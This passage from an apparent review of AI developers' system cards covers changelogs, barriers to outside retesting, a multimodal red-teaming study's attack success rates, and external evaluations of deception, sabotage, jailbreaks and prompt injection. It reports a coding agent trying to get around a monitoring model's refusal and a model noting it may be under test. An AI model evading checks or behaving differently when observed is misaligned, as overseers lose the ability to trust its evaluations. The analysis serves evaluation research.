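| 22 September | Corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice |
| 22 September | Added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 22 September | Noted that some alignment tests had changed, with new scores in the appendix |
| 29 September | Added an appendix on "dots", agents that work continuously for a user |

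OpenAI repeats some of these notes in the sections they affect, so a reader who goes straight to the HealthBench table will see that the scores have changed. But neither the log nor the note gives the old scores, so readers can't tell from the current card how large the error was or whether it had made Astra look better or worse.

OpenAI handled the updated alignment tests better because it kept the old results beside the new ones. One of these tests measures how often a coding agent tries to get around a refusal by a second model that checks its commands. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 5% in the main text and 7.3% in the appendix. This difference would look like a mistake if the log didn't record that the test had changed.

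The log is less useful for finding new results. The appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna contains a second table of image safety scores, and OpenAI reports that both models improved significantly on erotic content. But in the log, OpenAI mentions only "information about" the two models. It doesn't mention the original image section in any of the six entries, which suggests that it hasn't corrected that section, though only someone with a saved copy could be sure.

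Anthropic's June log for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more specific about one correction, which changes the setting at which Fable 5 performed best on a business simulation from "max effort" to "high effort". Another entry adds a credit for CAIS, which contributed to the Virology Capabilities Test evaluation. This can help readers work out which results came from outside Anthropic.

### What gets in the way of retesting

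In principle, anyone with an account could repeat OpenAI's image test on GPT-6 Astra, but they would have to write their own requests because OpenAI hasn't published the ones it used. If their score was lower than OpenAI's, they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had been too generous or their own requests were harder.

Outside reviewers would also need a grader, but OpenAI doesn't name its grader in the image section. It does name GPT-5.4 Thinking as the program that searches Astra's reasoning for signs that Astra is thinking about how it will be graded.

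The model may also have changed since its card was published, so a researcher who tests GPT-5.6 Sol today may not be testing the version described in the July card. Sometimes the model isn't available. When Simula published its review, Anthropic had shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in order to comply with an American export control order.

Outsiders can't switch off a product's filters, so when a filter blocks a reply, they learn that the product was safe in that case but not whether the model would have refused by itself. Some settings that developers test are also unavailable to outsiders. For example, OpenAI tested Astra with its reasoning turned off but has no current plans to offer that option.

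Terms of use also make retesting harder, because a researcher who sends hundreds of harmful requests may look like an attacker. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit malicious activity in biology and cybersecurity, and the company may restrict, suspend or ban accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help. Its programmes for vetted organisations allow more freedom, but OpenAI still monitors these organisations and blocks the most dangerous requests. Reviewers can therefore probably retest Astra's responses to hateful pictures more easily than its responses to photographs of a dangerous experiment.

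Simula found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results because the results depend on internal software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. It found similar practices at other leading developers. Cost is a smaller problem for image safety tests, since a few hundred requests with pictures are cheap and the main expense is paying people to read the replies.

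### The same requests with and without images

Researchers at Appen, a company that supplies data and human ratings for AI development, took on that expense. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, tested four models through their public services in May and June 2025. They recruited 26 experienced red teamers, who wrote 726 prompts in pairs. Each pair had one prompt that combined text with an image and one text-only equivalent. The prompts concerned illegal activity (334), unethical behaviour (256) and disinformation (136).

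The four models gave 2,904 responses. Seventeen annotators rated them on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", without knowing which model wrote a response or whether the prompt included an image. Some annotators had also written prompts, so the researchers discarded those annotators' ratings of responses to their own prompts. That left 47,408 ratings, or about 16 per response.

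Those models are now old, but Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same prompts to a newer model from each developer, and 12 annotators produced another 34,848 ratings. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have also been replaced.

The table gives what the researchers call the attack success rate. Lower is better.

| Developer | First-round model | With image | Text only | Second-round model | With image | Text only |
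|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 8% | 30% | GPT-5 | 27% | 26% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7% | 14% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | 61% | 64% | Pixtral Large | 50% | 60% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | 45% | 32% | Qwen Omni | 35% | 33% |

In the first round, the average was 31% with images and 35% without, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Alibaba's model was the only one that did worse with images. With 363 prompts of each kind, GPT-4o's 22-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

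Ford and colleagues describe the first-round rates as shares of prompts, but they match the share of individual ratings of any harm, however mild. If only ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse in their full tables are counted, GPT-4o's rates fall to 6% with images and 24% without, and Claude's to 2.5% and 9%, but the pattern stays the same.

The second paper gives two conflicting sets of first-round rates for GPT-4o. Its text gives 6.7% with images and 4.3% without, which would make images the more dangerous form. A table in its appendix gives 9% with images and 30% without. The table's figures are close to those in the first paper, so the numbers in the text are probably wrong.

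### Why GPT-5 did worse with images

Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the rate for prompts with images roughly tripled, while the rate for text fell slightly. Stricter annotation can't easily explain this difference, because the annotators didn't know which prompts had included images. The prompts should also have been easier for GPT-5 to resist, because the red teamers had partly fitted them to the older models. During the first round, they could revise a prompt after a model refused it.

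Better vision may be part of the reason, since GPT-4o may have given some harmless replies only because it misunderstood the pictures. Ford and colleagues also found that the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models refused outright much less often. A model that tries to give a partial, safe answer has more chances to write something an annotator considers mildly harmful.

The pairs aren't perfectly matched, however. In one, a fan asks for a singer's home address. The text version names her, and the image version shows her photograph. A model that won't identify people from photographs would pass the image version without having to decide whether to reveal an address. In 211 of the 363 prompts with images, the picture was harmless and the harmful part was in the typed text, so the results are weaker evidence about cases where the danger is mainly in the picture.

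Annotators agreed well overall, with a score of 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The score for Claude was only 0.53, mainly because annotators disagreed about whether a reply was a refusal or a harmless answer. This has little effect on the harm rates, since both count as harmless. The larger limits are that the researchers used only American English prompts, single exchanges and still images. Separate outside work, such as the study of how well GPT-4o recognises synthetic voices, covers speech.

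### Do these results agree with the cards?

The study's rates are much higher than OpenAI's. In OpenAI's image test, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave unsafe responses to 1% of illicit requests, compared with 27% in the study. Both results can be right, because the study's red teamers were trying to get around the models' safety training and its annotators counted mild harm. The annotators also judged harm by their own standards, while OpenAI's grader applies OpenAI's policies. A developer's policy might well allow one of the sample prompts, which asks for a persuasive paragraph supporting a presidential candidate, based on a meme with exaggerated claims.

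The results agree better with Google's cards, where text and image safety often change by different amounts or in different directions. GPT-5 improved slightly on text and got much worse with images, much as Gemini 3 Pro did in Google's tests. Microsoft found that its Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B failed about three times as often with images as with text, while GPT-4o failed far less often with images in the Appen study. Neither form seems to be consistently safer, so developers need to test both for each new model.

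Anthropic published no image red-teaming figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the study's 7% can't be compared with an official number. An outside test is most useful in such a case, even if it can't reproduce the developer's own methods.

### Evaluators with special access

Developers give some outside evaluators early versions of a model, versions without safeguards, or access to its reasoning. The table covers the work that OpenAI describes in its GPT-6 Astra card and two entries from Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

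| Evaluator | Model | What it tested | Non-text inputs in the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised cyberattacks and sabotage of safety research, in simulations | None mentioned |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | Deception and sabotage | None mentioned |
| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | None mentioned |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra | Biological abilities and refusals | Images in the Virology Capabilities Test |
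| Four unnamed companies | GPT-6 Astra | Ways around the safeguards | None mentioned |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 | Prompt injection | Screenshots, in the computer-use scenarios |
| METR | Mythos 5.1 | Ability to speed up AI research | None mentioned in the summary |

None of the descriptions of these evaluators' work includes the most basic image test, in which a user uploads a picture and makes a harmful request about it, although the evaluators may have used images that the developers didn't mention. Gray Swan's benchmark covers screens that an attacker has tampered with, and SecureBio's virology questions measure what a model knows. OpenAI also reports that outside and internal testers tried to attack its dots agents through attachments and found the agents resistant, but it doesn't say whether any attachments were pictures.

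Special access let the four companies that looked for ways around Astra's safeguards see which stage had blocked each attempt, which ordinary users can't see. But OpenAI set the criteria they worked to, and a method counted as serious only if it unlocked enough forbidden help without making the model much less capable. The finding that "no jailbreaks met the criteria" therefore doesn't mean that nobody got anything harmful out of the model.

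Outside reviewers often get brief access. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of those days. Apollo found little misbehaviour, but in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra either way. OpenAI deserves credit for including that caveat, since the low rates alone would have been more flattering.

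Most testing still happens inside the companies. Anthropic says it ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. It also gives outside evaluators different versions of a model, some with safety training and some without. An evaluator with both versions could send each the same harmful pictures and measure how much difference the training makes, a comparison ordinary customers can't make.

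Readers can learn more when evaluators publish their own work. The paper by Dziemian and colleagues, which the British and American institutes helped produce, and SecureBio's paper on its virology test explain the methods in much more detail than a system card does. But these papers may not cover the newest models, for which readers may have only the developer's summary.

### Claims that depend on private records

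Some results depend on a person's judgement of replies that only the developer can see. For example, OpenAI attributed GPT-5.2's poor image score on self-harm partly to the grader. Running the model again wouldn't show whether people at OpenAI judged those particular replies correctly.

Developers can make such claims easier to assess without publishing the replies. OpenAI reports that in each of two tests of how Astra behaves when it has hours to work, its monitor flagged one sample for trying to get around a restriction. Staff read both samples and judged them false positives. Outsiders can't check that judgement, but they know it changed each result by at most one sample. Google's statement about its flagged replies gives no such limit.

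An auditor could check these judgements if the developer gave them access to its records. The annual audits that Illinois will require would help with image safety only if they covered these tests and the auditors could see the original pictures and replies.
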